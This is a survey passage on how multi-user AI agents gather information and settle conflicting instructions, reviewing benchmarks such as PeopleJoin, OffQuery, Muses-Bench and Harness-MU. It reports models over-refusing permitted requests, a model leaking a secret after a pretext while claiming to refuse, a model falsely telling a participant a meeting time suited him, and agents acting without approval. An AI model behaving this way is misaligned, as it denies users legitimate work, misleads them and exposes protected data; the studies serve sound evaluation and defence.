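The builder in the puzzle can work out from the seating plan who sees what, but an agent at work often has only a vague description of what each colleague knows. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) tests how well agents cope with this. Its benchmark, PeopleJoin, consists of fictitious organizations with 2 to 20 members. Language models play the members, each of whom holds a different document. One member gives the agent a question. The agent can search that member's documents, read short descriptions of the other members,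 and exchange private messages with them.

The researchers made the test harder in three ways. They split one table between two people, so that neither could give a full answer. They removed another table, so that some questions had no answer. They also described some people as having information that a colleague actually had, though these people could name the colleague if the agent asked. The test had 500 questions, each of which required the agent to contact 1.5 people on average.

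| Method, using GPT-4 Turbo | Answer score, out of 100 | Messages per question | Share of contacted people who were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact nobody | 19.2 | 4.1 | Does not apply |
| Send everyone the user's question once | 34.6 | 11.4 | 37% |
| Choose whom to contact and what to ask | 54.8 | 9.0 | 61% |
| Ideal agent | 100 | 7.0 | 100% |

The agent that chose its contacts reached 89 percent of the people it needed and did far better than the agent that wrote to everyone. But the comparison doesn't show that contacting everyone is itself a mistake, because the agent that wrote to everyone also passed on the user's question unchanged and had instructions to write to each person only once, so it couldn't follow up on replies.

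The choosing agent did worst on referrals. It scored 38.0 on questions where it had to go through one person to find another, compared with 50.0 where a table was split and 87.5 where there was no answer to find. A calculation that looks only one question ahead would also handle referrals badly. When Chen says that Dante has the figures, the agent still can't answer the user's question, so the calculation would give the reply no value, even though it tells the agent whom to ask next. An agent can allow for this by adding "If you don't have it, who would?" whenever it isn't sure it is asking the right person.

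Jhamtani and colleagues then examined 40 answers that were wrong or incomplete. In half of them, the agent had not contacted everyone relevant. Sometimes it gave a wrong answer as a result, and sometimes it told the user it couldn't get all the information. In another quarter, it contacted people but worded its question badly or too narrowly, so they concluded they had nothing relevant.

Suppose a user wants the budgets of all departments whose heads were born in Ohio, but Dante has the budgets and someone else has the birthplaces. If the agent sends Dante the whole question, he can truthfully reply that he has no information about where anyone was born. The agent should instead ask him for each department's budget and match the budgets to the birthplaces itself.

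A second set of tasks required agents to collect news articles from colleagues and summarize them. With GPT-4 Turbo, 99 percent of the people the agent contacted were relevant. But in 38 percent of the 40 failures that the researchers examined, the agent got one answer from a colleague who had several documents on the topic and didn't ask a follow-up question.

To check the simulated colleagues, the researchers had people play one colleague the agent needed in each of 100 tasks. The agent scored 50 with the human participants and 44 in the full simulation. The people wrote slightly longer replies and asked more clarifying questions than the simulated colleagues did, which suggests that a real person can sometimes make up for a poor question. But the researchers had told them to behave as respectful colleagues, and real colleagues may be busy or ignore the message.

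GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current agents, though newer ones can still make the same kinds of mistake. PeopleJoin also covers only the search for people who know something. It has a single principal, in Yang et al.'s terms, and none of the colleagues in the benchmark has a requirement that the agent might break.

### Choosing one person and one question

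Two studies from 2026 come closer to the choice discussed in this section because the agent must name a person and write a question in the same turn. Neither gives a good measure of how well agents choose the person.

*ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) introduced the Clue Selector Game, in which an agent has ten turns to identify a secret number. The number is between 1 and 100 in training and up to 200 in the test. Each of five clue holders is responsible for certain properties of the number, such as whether it is even or lies in a certain range. On each turn, the agent picks one holder and asks about a property. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, with ECHO, a method that rewards each question for the possibilities it rules out.

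| Player | Games solved | Questions that ruled nothing out | Turns on which it picked the designated holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, untrained | 8.0% | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 29.8% | 17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.1% | 25.4% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained with ECHO | 45.3% | 18.6% | 18.3% |

The trained model solved more than five times as many games as it did before training, and slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far larger model. The improvement must have come mainly from better questions, because every player in the table chose the designated holder less often than the about 20 percent expected from picking at random among five.

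The design of the game explains this, because it gave the agent little reason to learn whom to ask and few clues to learn from. Picking a suitable holder earned a bonus of 0.05, while ruling out possibilities earned up to 1. The prompt that Nath and colleagues reprint lists what the agent has asked each holder but not what each holder covers. GPT-4o-mini answered for all five holders and always had access to the secret number, so a question to the wrong holder could still get a useful answer.

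A looser measure checks only whether the chosen holder's topics included the type of question. By this measure, the trained model scored 58 percent, compared with 24 percent before training. Habit could partly explain this result, since the model sent more than half of its questions to a single holder and about 61 percent of the clues it received were about ranges. The game would test the choice of holder better if holders couldn't answer questions outside their own topics, as Director 1 can't describe the far wall.

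Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, studied groups in which each participant has separate information. Their benchmark, OffQuery, contains 1,310 medical cases and 93 disaster situations. AI agents each receive part of the facts and must together answer a multiple-choice question about what is wrong with the patient or how to respond to the disaster. One agent also holds a plausible but false statement, and the summary that all the agents can read contains further false information.

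One of the methods they tested puts a coordinator in charge. The paper calls it the "Instructor", but its job is to ask questions. On each turn, the coordinator reviews what the group has established and what is missing, then chooses one agent and asks it one question. The table compares the percentage of correct final answers under this method and under open discussion, in which every agent first shares what it considers important and then revises its opinion after reading the others'. In the first group of medical cases, GPT-4o could reach the correct answer using only the accurate version of the shared facts.

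| Model and method | Medical, shared facts enough | Medical, private facts needed | Disaster response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, coordinator | 44.4 | 39.5 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o, open discussion | 66.9 | 62.7 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, coordinator | 86.7 | 84.5 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, open discussion | 81.6 | 83.5 | 55.9 |

Asking one agent at a time worked slightly better than discussion when the model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, but much worse when it was GPT-4o. One possible reason is that a targeted question brings out only what the coordinator already knows is missing, while participants in a discussion can volunteer facts that nobody thought to ask about. A weaker model is probably worse at noticing gaps, so relying on targeted questions hurts it more. The study doesn't report how often the coordinator chose the right agent, so we can't tell from the scores whether it asked the wrong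 agent, asked a poor question or made a poor final judgment.

An instructor can make up for some of this if the agent lets them add information it didn't ask for. The prompt for the agents being questioned allowed them to briefly mention other relevant information. An agent working with people can similarly end a targeted question with "Is there anything else about this that I should know?"

### One person or the whole group?

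If the agent doesn't know who has the answer, it can ask everyone at once. Suppose exactly one of the three directors knows, and the agent can't tell which. Reading a message takes one minute, and replying takes another. If the agent asks them one at a time, it will contact two people on average, and their reading and replying will take four minutes in total. If it messages all three at once, reading will take three minutes in total and replying will take one, assuming that those who don't know stay silent. That is also four minutes, but the agent waits for only one reply.

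Under these assumptions, the two methods take up the same amount of people's time, whatever the size of the group. Asking one person at a time takes less once the agent has some idea who knows the answer. If it is 80 percent sure that Director 2 knows, with the remaining chance divided equally between the others, and it asks Director 2 first, it will contact 1.3 people on average and take up 2.6 minutes. A group question then makes sense mainly when the answer is urgent or everyone needs to hear it.

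An agent that asks a group a question must also decide who may answer and how many answers it needs. *Scaling up from Dialogue to Multilogue* (Ginzburg and Fernández, 2005) examines how short answers such as "the left one" work when more than two people are talking. Between two people, a short answer usually comes right after its question, but in a larger group several people may answer in turn, so a reply can come many turns later. An agent in a busy channel must therefore match each "yes" to the right question before acting on it.

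The agent also has to know when a question has been fully answered. "What color is the bottom block?" needs only one answer from someone who can see it, but "Does this layer match your picture?" needs an answer from all three directors, because none of them can check another's picture. When everyone has to answer, the agent should tell the group so, then keep a list of who hasn't replied.

One person's answer sometimes counts for others. Eshghi and Healey (2016), in *Collective Contexts in Conversation*, studied people who act as a coalition within a larger conversation. In recorded conversations, they found that a person who had said nothing could share the same context as a partner who had responded. They call this "grounding by proxy" because one member responds on behalf of another. When they weakened the context that coalition members appeared to share in an experiment, the members worked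 to make up for it.

One member of the networking team may therefore be able to confirm what the whole team means by "VIP traffic". The directors may form a coalition in some respects, since they want the same structure, but none of them can answer questions about another's picture. Grounding also concerns understanding rather than consent. When one colleague acknowledges a plan, the others may well have understood it too, but the agent can't conclude that they have all agreed to it.

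Open discussion can also blur who said what. In OffQuery, models had to identify which agent had started with the false statement after the agents had discussed the case. Seven models succeeded 14.3 percent of the time on average across the three sets of cases, which is about as good as guessing among the five to eight agents in a typical case. In the first group of medical cases, GPT-4o found the source 15.2 percent of the time when given the agents' opinions after discussion, but 65.3 percent of the time when given their original statements. The agents had presumably adopted one another's claims during the discussion, so the false one no longer stood out.

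A group's shared summary can still contain false statements when the group answers correctly. On average, the groups chose the right answer 64.7 percent of the time but scored only 43.1 percent on keeping true facts in the summary and removing false ones. Wan and colleagues took 100 medical cases in which the answer was right but false information remained, then asked for a broader treatment plan. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the correct facts.

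An agent with several instructors faces the same risk. If Director 2 confirms that the orange block is long, the builder can place it correctly and still have "small orange block at (0,0)" in its notes, which may mislead it the next time it repairs the wall. When an answer settles a point, the agent should correct every statement it affects. Here, it should also record that Director 1 was describing the end of the block.

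The study also supports collecting individual answers before showing people a shared summary. Reading an accurate summary before the discussion helped the agents little compared with reading it afterwards. When the summary contained false information, reading it early consistently led to worse answers. The researchers' method, ReGround, checks the private statements against one another, then uses them to correct the summary. With GPT-4o, it answered 76.6, 66.1 and 80.6 percent of the three sets correctly, more than either open discussion or the coordinator. All the participants were AI agents, so people might be more or less easily swayed.

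Unlike the builder at the table, who can't keep the directors from hearing one another, an assistant that exchanges private messages can ask each person separately. It has good reason to do so when it suspects that someone is mistaken. It can record who gave each answer and then post the result where everyone can object.

### Wording the question

The agent should phrase a question from the viewpoint of the instructor it is asking. The builder could ask Director 2, "In the bottom row of your picture, does the orange block fill only the left cell, or the left and middle cells?" Director 2 can answer this by looking at the tablet. If the builder asked about cells (0,0) and (0,1) instead, Director 2 would first have to work out how the picture fits the builder's grid, and could get that wrong.

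A question to the group needs a shared reference instead, such as a block that everyone can see. The middle cell in Director 1's bottom row is (1,0), but in Director 2's it is (0,1). If the builder asks everyone what is in the middle cell, both directors may answer correctly about different places, and their answers will seem to conflict because of how the question was worded. In the release example, the assistant can ask the marketer about Wednesday morning in Tokyo, but a message to the whole channel should give the time zone.

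The agent should offer the alternatives it is deciding between. Krentsel and colleagues observe that people can often judge a concrete behavior more easily than state a general rule. Their example is someone who sees that an agent has processed a four-figure refund and only then realizes that refunds need human approval. Asking "Should a refund of €2,000 wait for your approval?" is therefore likely to get a more useful answer than asking "What is your policy on refunds?"

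Good alternatives also divide the possibilities evenly. Suppose the remaining possibilities are equally likely and a share *p* of them would make the answer to a yes-or-no question "yes". The answer then rules out a fraction 2p(1 − p) of them on average. Nath and colleagues use this to explain why their trained model came to ask so many range questions, which can cut the list of numbers in half. With 16 possible layouts, "Is it this one?" rules out about 12 percent on average, while a question that splits them eight and eight rules out half. An even split is a good choice only if the layouts call for different actions.

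A list of alternatives can also push someone toward an answer that doesn't fit. The agent should let the person answer "neither", "I don't know" or "ask someone else". If it has no sensible alternatives to offer, as when the HuRDL participants came across tools they had never heard of, an open question is better.

When instructors' statements clash, the agent has to decide whether to mention the clash. Mentioning it helps the instructor see what needs explaining. If the builder tells Director 2 that someone else described the orange block as filling one cell, Director 2 may realize that the other person is looking at the end of the block. But the same remark could make Director 2 doubt a correct reading. OffQuery guards against this by instructing its coordinator not to unnecessarily bias the agent it questions toward a particular answer.

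The agent can often get both benefits by asking in two steps. It first asks Director 2 what the picture shows, without mentioning anyone else's description. If the answer doesn't explain the conflict, the agent quotes the conflicting statement and asks how both could be true. The first answer is then independent evidence, because the agent got it before quoting the other statement. If each question takes a lot of time or effort and the person asked is unlikely to be swayed, the agent can combine the steps.

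The agent should quote the statement that clashes instead of summarizing the disagreement. For example, "One description says 'small'; yours says 'large'" gives Director 2 something specific to explain. A summary such as "There is a conflict about the orange block" is too vague for that, and it may suggest that somebody has made a mistake even if both descriptions are accurate.

The agent doesn't always have to say whose statement it is quoting, and sometimes it must not. In the framework that Yang and colleagues propose, each user has a private session with the agent. What a user says there is private by default, and access rules determine who else may learn it. The agent may therefore need something a user said to choose its next question, but not be allowed to repeat it to the rest of the group.

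Suppose B has told the workshop agent in confidence that the budget limit is €500 because B's department is in financial difficulty. To find out whether A would accept the smaller room, the agent can ask, "Would 30 seats be enough?" It should not add "since B's department can't afford more", because that would reveal what B said in confidence. The agent should still keep B's reason in its record of who said what.

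A question can reveal a secret without stating it. Suppose the lawyer tells the release assistant in confidence that a legal dispute may delay the release, and the assistant then asks the marketer whether the announcement could move to Friday. Before the question, the marketer thought there was a 10 percent chance of legal trouble. The marketer also knows that the assistant always asks about other dates when there is legal trouble, but asks for only 20 percent of releases without it. After the question, the marketer should put the chance of legal trouble at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36 percent.

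If the assistant asked about a fallback date for every release, the marketer would learn nothing from the question, and their estimate would stay at 10 percent. Routine questions take some attention, but they let an agent get the answer without revealing why it asked. When no routine question would cover the point, the assistant should ask the lawyer how much it may tell the marketer.

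## Who decides when the instructors really disagree?

Suppose the workshop agent has asked every useful question and confirmed that A needs 40 seats, B has only €500, and C insists on Friday. Only three rooms are free, and none meets all these requirements. Someone has to give way, and the agent can't find out who that should be by asking more about rooms or wishes.

Even complete knowledge of everyone's preferences would not be enough to settle a real disagreement. Suppose each person honestly scores each room from 0 to 10, taking into account everything they care about.

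| Room | A | B | C | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: 50 seats, €450, Thursday | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| R2: 30 seats, €400, Friday | 4 | 10 | 5 | 19 | 4 |
| R3: 60 seats, €900, Friday | 10 | 1 | 7 | 18 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes the total score books R1. An agent that tries to leave nobody badly off compares each room's lowest score and books R2. An agent instructed to put A first books R3. All three use the same nine scores and differ only in the rule they apply, which isn't a fact about the rooms or about what anyone wants.

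The value-of-information formula assumes such a rule, because it gives each action a single value. The agent can still ask a useful question about procedure: "Who decides between the seats, the budget and the date?"

### Five ways to settle a conflict

If the group has agreed on an order of authority, the agent can follow the instruction of whoever ranks highest. This is fast and predictable, it works when some people are away, and the agent doesn't have to judge whose wishes matter more. But a strict order ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. If A ranks highest, the agent books R3 instead of R1, which gives A one point more and B eight points fewer.

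Letting the owner of each matter decide gives the choice to the person responsible for it. In the release example, the lawyer decides whether the wording is legally safe, and the marketer decides when to publish within the limits the lawyer sets. The workshop example is harder, because A owns the number of seats, B the budget and C the date. Each can relax their own requirement, but none can decide for the group which of the three to relax, so the agent has to find someone with authority over the whole event.

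The agent can also bring the people together to negotiate, and they may come up with options that weren't on its list. For example, R3 costs €400 more than B can spend, so A and C might offer to pay the difference. The agent can help by stating which wishes conflict and which single concessions would resolve the conflict. However, negotiation takes everyone's time and may favor whoever argues hardest. It may also pressure B to reveal the department's financial difficulty.

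Another approach is to combine everyone's preferences with a formula, such as choosing the option with the highest total score. This includes people who would lose a negotiation or rank low in a hierarchy, and it reflects how strongly each person feels. But someone has to choose the formula, and people who know it may exaggerate their preferences.

Finally, the agent can stop and report the conflict. This leaves the decision with people, and it is the safest choice when a mistake would be hard to undo. But stopping favors whichever instructor wants to wait. If the lawyer wants nothing published before Friday and the marketer wants to publish on Wednesday, an agent that waits for them to agree does what the lawyer wants.

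An agent can use several of these methods in turn. It can check whether one person owns the whole decision and, if nobody does, give the group a deadline to agree. If they miss it, the agent can take the options to whoever has authority over the group. It should ask who that is at the start of the job, before anyone knows whom the answer will favor.

### What can go wrong when an agent combines preferences

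An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of helping someone, in which an agent acts for a person whose preferences it has to learn. With only one person, the person and the agent want the same result, so the person has no reason to mislead the agent. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people. The agent tries to maximize some combination of everyone's preferences, while each person wants the best result for themselves.

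If the agent books the room with the highest total score, people have a reason to exaggerate. For example, if C knows the others' scores and reports 0, 5 and 10 for R1, R2 and R3 instead of 2, 5 and 7, the totals become 18, 19 and 21, and the agent books R3 instead of R1. C's true score rises from 2 to 7, but B's falls from 9 to 1, and the true total falls from 20 to 18. Asking C "How much does Friday matter to you?" wouldn't help, because C can exaggerate in that answer too.

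Changing the formula doesn't remove the problem. Fickinger and colleagues apply a 1973 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. They call a method *straightforward* if each person has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. If people care much less about their demonstrations of what they want than about what the agent does afterwards, a method without an element of chance is straightforward only if it lets a single person choose or allows only two possible outcomes. So with three rooms, any method without an element of chance that gives everyone a say will sometimes reward people for tailoring their answers to what they expect others to say.

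In a simulated test of this, two people each showed the agent one path through a small grid, and the agent inferred a shared goal from both. The second person valued two features of the grid almost equally. When the first person cared only about one of those features, the second did best by showing their true favorite path. When the first cared only about a third feature, the second did better by showing a misleading path, which pulled the agent's estimate back toward what the second person wanted.

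People have less reason to lie when they bear the consequences. In another version of the game, people first operate the agent themselves and live with the results. The agent then makes one choice for everyone, counting each person's most frequent choice as a vote. The paper's bound implies that honesty is the best strategy if everyone has more than 20 turns before the vote, no option is worth more than 1 to anybody, and each person's favorite is worth at least 0.1 more to them than their next choice.

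People won't book 20 rooms before a workshop, but an office assistant may already have seen which rooms C books for C's own meetings. Those bookings are better evidence than C's answer during a dispute, because acting on a false preference would have hurt only C. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) also have people first do some of the work for their own benefit. They prove that their method makes honesty the best strategy without giving one person control or limiting the choice to two outcomes.

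Payments can have a similar effect. Under the VCG mechanism, anyone whose answer changes the outcome pays the amount the others lose as a result. Without C, A and B would get R1, which is worth 18 points to them. C's exaggeration changes the choice to R3, which is worth only 11 to them, so C would pay the equivalent of 7 points to gain 5. This works only if people can express their scores in money, which colleagues may be unwilling to do.

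Even honest answers can mislead an agent that asks the wrong question. If it asks only for each person's favorite room, A and C say R3 and B says R2. R3 wins the vote even though it has the lowest total of the three rooms. R1 has the highest total but is nobody's favorite. Fickinger and colleagues prove that an agent told only people's favorites can keep losing value at a steady rate, however many decisions it makes.

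Totals also depend on how people use the scale. C's scores add up to 14, while A's add up to 23. Fickinger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone's values have the same sum. If the workshop agent rescales the scores so that each person's total is the same, R2 has the highest total instead of R1. The agent can't find out which scale is right by asking more questions about rooms.

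Even if colleagues are usually honest, the agent should rely more on facts that others can check, such as the number of people who have registered, than on how strongly people say they feel.

### How Muses-Bench tests an agent with several principals

Yang and colleagues call their set of tests Muses-Bench. It rests on a general model in which the agent looks for the action *a* that gives the highest value of:

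w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

Each person's value for the action, Uᵢ(a), now has a weight, wᵢ. The agent may choose only actions that a stated policy allows. The policy can bar an action that satisfies a junior person's request at the expense of a senior person's conflicting request, or an action that reveals information to someone without permission to see it.

The three tests cover following instructions, controlling access to information and scheduling meetings. The researchers fix the weights and the policy in advance in all three, so the tests measure whether a model complies with rules, not whether it can work out a fair compromise. The table gives scores out of 100 for seven of the 26 models.

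| Model | Choosing which requests to accept | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorized users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
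| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.2 | 34.5 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 22.9 |

### Conflicting instructions

The instruction test has two parts, with two to ten users per case. In 304 cases, the model decides which requests to accept and which to refuse. In another 1,298, it must carry out requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a report of at most 100 words. Each user has a numbered level of authority, and the prompt includes the rule that the user with the higher level prevails in any conflict.

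GPT-5.2 chose requests poorly, mainly because it rejected too many. It accepted only 46 percent of the requests it should have accepted and found the complete correct set in 11 percent of cases.

Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy when requests were compatible | Accuracy when they conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
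| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 50% |

Some of this drop may have nothing to do with disagreement. In a further experiment, the researchers removed the conflict by giving four models one user's request at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 66.5 percent on requests from the conflicting cases, compared with 87.3 percent on requests from the compatible ones. GPT-5.2 also showed a gap, though a smaller one. The requests in the conflicting cases were apparently harder for these two models even without the conflict. Competing requests did lower Qwen3 30B's accuracy, which rose from 60.2 to 71.2 percent in the conflicting cases when the model was given only the senior user's request.

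This test measures whether a model can rank instructions by authority, not whether it asks useful questions. The prompt states the order of authority and includes all the requests, and the model replies once. It gains nothing by asking the chief executive whether the halt covers the engineer's project, because nobody will answer. A high score shows that a model can apply an order of authority, but not that it would notice when no order of authority had been given or find out who had the right to set one.

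### Privacy against usefulness

In the access test, the model guards a confidential item, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Simulated users talk to the model for several rounds. In some cases, users who aren't on the list claim to be authorized, invent an emergency or play a role. The privacy score falls when the model reveals the item to someone who isn't on the list, and the usefulness score falls when it withholds the item from someone who is.

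Most models did well on one score at the expense of the other. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost no private information, but it failed about four in ten of the authorized users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served nearly all of them but had the lowest privacy score of the 26 models. GLM-5.3 came closest to doing both. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) found a similar trade-off in agents that represent one principal against another party, such as a car seller against a buyer.

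Privacy also weakened as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorized request, but revealed a secret session number after the user gave a pretext. It did this while still saying it couldn't allow access to the vault.

When the researchers replayed the same conversations with only one user speaking, all four models they tested served authorized users better. GPT-5.2's usefulness score rose by 39 points. But it leaked information in 32 percent of cases when alone with an attacker, and in none when legitimate users were also present. So developers can't assume that a model that is safe with one user will be safe with several, or vice versa.

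### Scheduling a meeting

The scheduling test has 216 cases. In half of them, participants state all their constraints at the start, and in the rest they hold some back until the agent asks. The agent succeeds if its final time meets the stated constraints of everyone whose attendance is required. So the test measures whether the agent can find a time that suits all of them, but not whether it can decide who should give way when no such time exists.

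GLM-5.3 had the highest overall success rate, 80.1 percent. Its rate was 85.2 percent when participants stated everything at the start and 75.0 percent when they held something back. Most other models also did worse in the second case, which suggests that they did not ask for everything they needed.

Some models also declared agreement too soon. In one case, Llama 3 70B proposed Wednesday at 10:30, and a participant called Rupert replied that he was available that day only at 11:00 or 14:00. The model had asked the right question but ignored his answer. It announced a consensus on 10:30, told Rupert that the time worked for him as well, and listed him as attending.

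In another experiment, the researchers had a single organizer speak for everyone, using the participants' calendars. The constraints stayed the same, but success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models. Yang and colleagues conclude that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty. Having one organizer also made the job easier because the agent could get every answer from one place and had nobody to persuade.

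The success rates depend partly on which model plays the participants. When GPT-4o mini replaced DeepSeek V3 in that role, success fell by 3 to 28 points. People rated the plausibility of 30 cases from each of the access and scheduling tests, giving an average of 4.18 out of 5. These ratings support the choice of situations but don't show that real colleagues would reply as the simulated ones did.

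### Moving the rules outside the model

If an organization has already decided who may see what and whose instruction wins, ordinary software can enforce those rules. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, describe a system that does this without retraining the model. It has four parts:

1. A *gatekeeper* looks up each user's permissions before the model writes anything. A user can't change them by claiming to be a director.
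2. A *mediator*, which uses a language model, plans how to treat each request. If a senior user wants a letter to end "Yours sincerely" and a junior one wants "Best regards", the senior user's wording wins. A third user's request for three bullet points can still go ahead, because it doesn't clash with the ending.
3. Separate *workers* write the replies. Each worker sees one user's request and history, so an attacker can't slip instructions into another user's conversation.
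4. A *compliance checker*, made of ordinary code, searches each reply for protected text and replaces any leak with a refusal. In the instruction test, it also checks conditions such as length and wording and sends failures back for correction.

Fan and colleagues ran four models on the access and instruction tests from Muses-Bench, with and without this system.

| Model | Authorized users served, without → with | Accuracy on conflicting instructions, without → with |
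|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60% → 99% | 87% → 97% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 72% → 99% | 85% → 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% → 99% | 58% → 92% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% → 59% | 31% → 78% |

No model leaked anything with the system in place. Privacy and usefulness both improved, except where privacy was already perfect. The system used many more tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, because each user had a separate worker. The workers ran in parallel, so the access test still took 11 percent less time with DeepSeek.

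The perfect privacy score was almost guaranteed, because the checker searches for the same protected text that the test uses to detect a leak. A worker that described a salary as "just under six figures" could get past both. The instruction results have a similar weakness, because the checker used the same kind of tests as the scoring. However, its corrections added only 3 to 7 points in the conflicting cases, so most of GPT-4.1 nano's improvement there came from the earlier steps.

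Harness-MU enforces decisions that someone else has made, because it receives each person's authority as fixed data. The mediator's instructions let it follow, partly follow or defer a request, but not ask who should decide. Fan and colleagues didn't run Harness-MU on the scheduling test, where the agent must ask questions to succeed. They also note that simulated users don't capture unclear delegation or informal authority. An organization would still need a way to settle cases its rules don't cover, such as A, B and C's workshop.

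### What developers' rules say about several users

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should treat conflicting instructions, and these rules mainly rank instructors by role. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January, names three types of principal: Anthropic itself, *operators*, who build products with the model, and *users*, who talk to it. The model should generally trust them in that order, but users have some protections that operators can't remove.

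OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) uses a similar order, called the chain of command, to reconcile multiple instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explains that an instruction's authority depends on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer or a user.

These rankings don't settle a dispute between two people in the same role. If the marketer and the lawyer both type into one conversation, they are both users, and neither outranks the other by role. The company that sets up the assistant, the operator, has to supply the missing rule. Anthropic's document lets operators expand or restrict what users may change and give a user as much trust as an operator has. An operator could tell the release assistant that the lawyer's decision is final on legal wording and the marketer's on timing.

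Askell and colleagues also write that the model should respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview," which resembles letting the owner decide. They add that it should treat instructions inside a shared document or email as information, not commands. If the marketer forwards an email in which the lawyer writes "Delay the announcement," the assistant should recognize a possible conflict and ask the lawyer, if it can, rather than simply obey.

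### Does ranking by seniority give the wrong people the last word?

An agent that always sides with the most senior person could worsen existing inequalities of power. A junior employee can try to persuade a human assistant or appeal to someone else, but has no such chance when a program silently drops their request. The program can also do this in every conversation in the company.

Yang and colleagues describe the fixed hierarchy in their test as a setting for the experiment, not a recommendation. They argue that in real use, authority should come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent, and people should be able to contest the assistant's decision.

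They also tested whether models favor people with senior job titles. In one version of the instruction test, they gave the most authority to the person with the most junior title and explained that authority followed ownership of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 63.6 percent, while the other three models' accuracy barely changed. So at least one model relied partly on seniority even when the instructions told it not to. An operator that wants the task's owner to decide should test whether its model follows the owner even when the owner has a junior title, such as intern.

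A ranking can also exclude the person who knows most. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues deleted every request from lower-ranking users before the model received it. Accuracy in the conflicting cases rose from 49.5 to 64.8 percent for GPT-4o mini but fell from 60.3 to 55.2 percent for Qwen3 30B. The fall is small enough to be chance, but the researchers warn that such filtering can remove context the model needs.

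The best argument for an order of authority is that the alternatives also give someone power. An agent that decides for itself who is wisest, or chooses its own weights for A, B and C, makes a decision that nobody authorized it to make. Senior people are also often accountable for the results, and a known order lets everyone predict what the agent will do.

An agent can respect that order without ignoring what junior people know. Suppose the chief executive orders an immediate halt to the new model, and the engineer knows that stopping tonight would destroy three weeks of work, while stopping tomorrow would lose nothing. The agent should pass this on and ask whether the halt can wait until tomorrow. The chief executive still decides, but now knows what would be lost. If the halt is urgent because the model may be dangerous, the agent should stop the work first and report the loss afterwards.

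The agent should also tell the engineer what the chief executive decided and how to object. It should keep the overruled request on record so that anyone reviewing the decision can see whether the chief executive knew about the three weeks of work.

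## What keeps the agent from acting too early?

An agent that knows whom to ask and who has the final word can still act before asking anyone. It may do so even when it notices that something is missing.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested an extreme case by replacing the task description with a meaningless placeholder and letting the model either take its next action or ask a question. GPT-5.6 Sol took an ordinary action in 81 percent of its responses in a simulated household, 37 percent in simulated science experiments and 95 percent in a simulated online shop. Some models took an action even in responses that noted the task was missing. The models could still see earlier actions, so they may sometimes have guessed the goal from those.

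*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes similar cases in ordinary office work. Gemini 3 Flash forwarded an email and saved a chart without asking, even though a grammatical break in the instruction strongly suggested that part of it was missing. In *ClarEval*, a coding agent told to "clean up" some data might delete every row with a missing value. Acting on the most likely reading like this was the most common failure when the agent had only one turn.

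An agent may also act early because the first clear instruction looks like the whole task. "Put a small orange block in the far left corner" gives a size, a color and a place, but it doesn't show that Director 2 has something to add. This is a conjecture, though *AM-Bench* (2026) offers some indirect support. It compares tasks with missing information to tasks with ambiguous information, then estimates how agents would have done if they had received the information they asked for.

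Agents succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. If their questions had been answered, they would have succeeded 5 points more often when it was missing. When a constraint was missing, answers would have barely changed the gap, leaving it at 33.6 points. This may be because agents ask what they are supposed to do but seldom ask whether there are rules nobody has mentioned. With several instructors, such a rule may come from someone who hasn't spoken yet, like the lawyer who must approve the release announcement.

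Training could also encourage early action, though this too is a conjecture. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a web browser for simulated users. Agents sometimes scored lower than they had on the original wording of the same task. In 11 percent of these cases, the agent had stopped because the user wanted a draft or a review first, and the automatic checker counted the unfinished task as a failure. Using that checker's scores as rewards in training would teach an agent to finish such tasks without waiting for the user's approval.

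### How seldom agents ask

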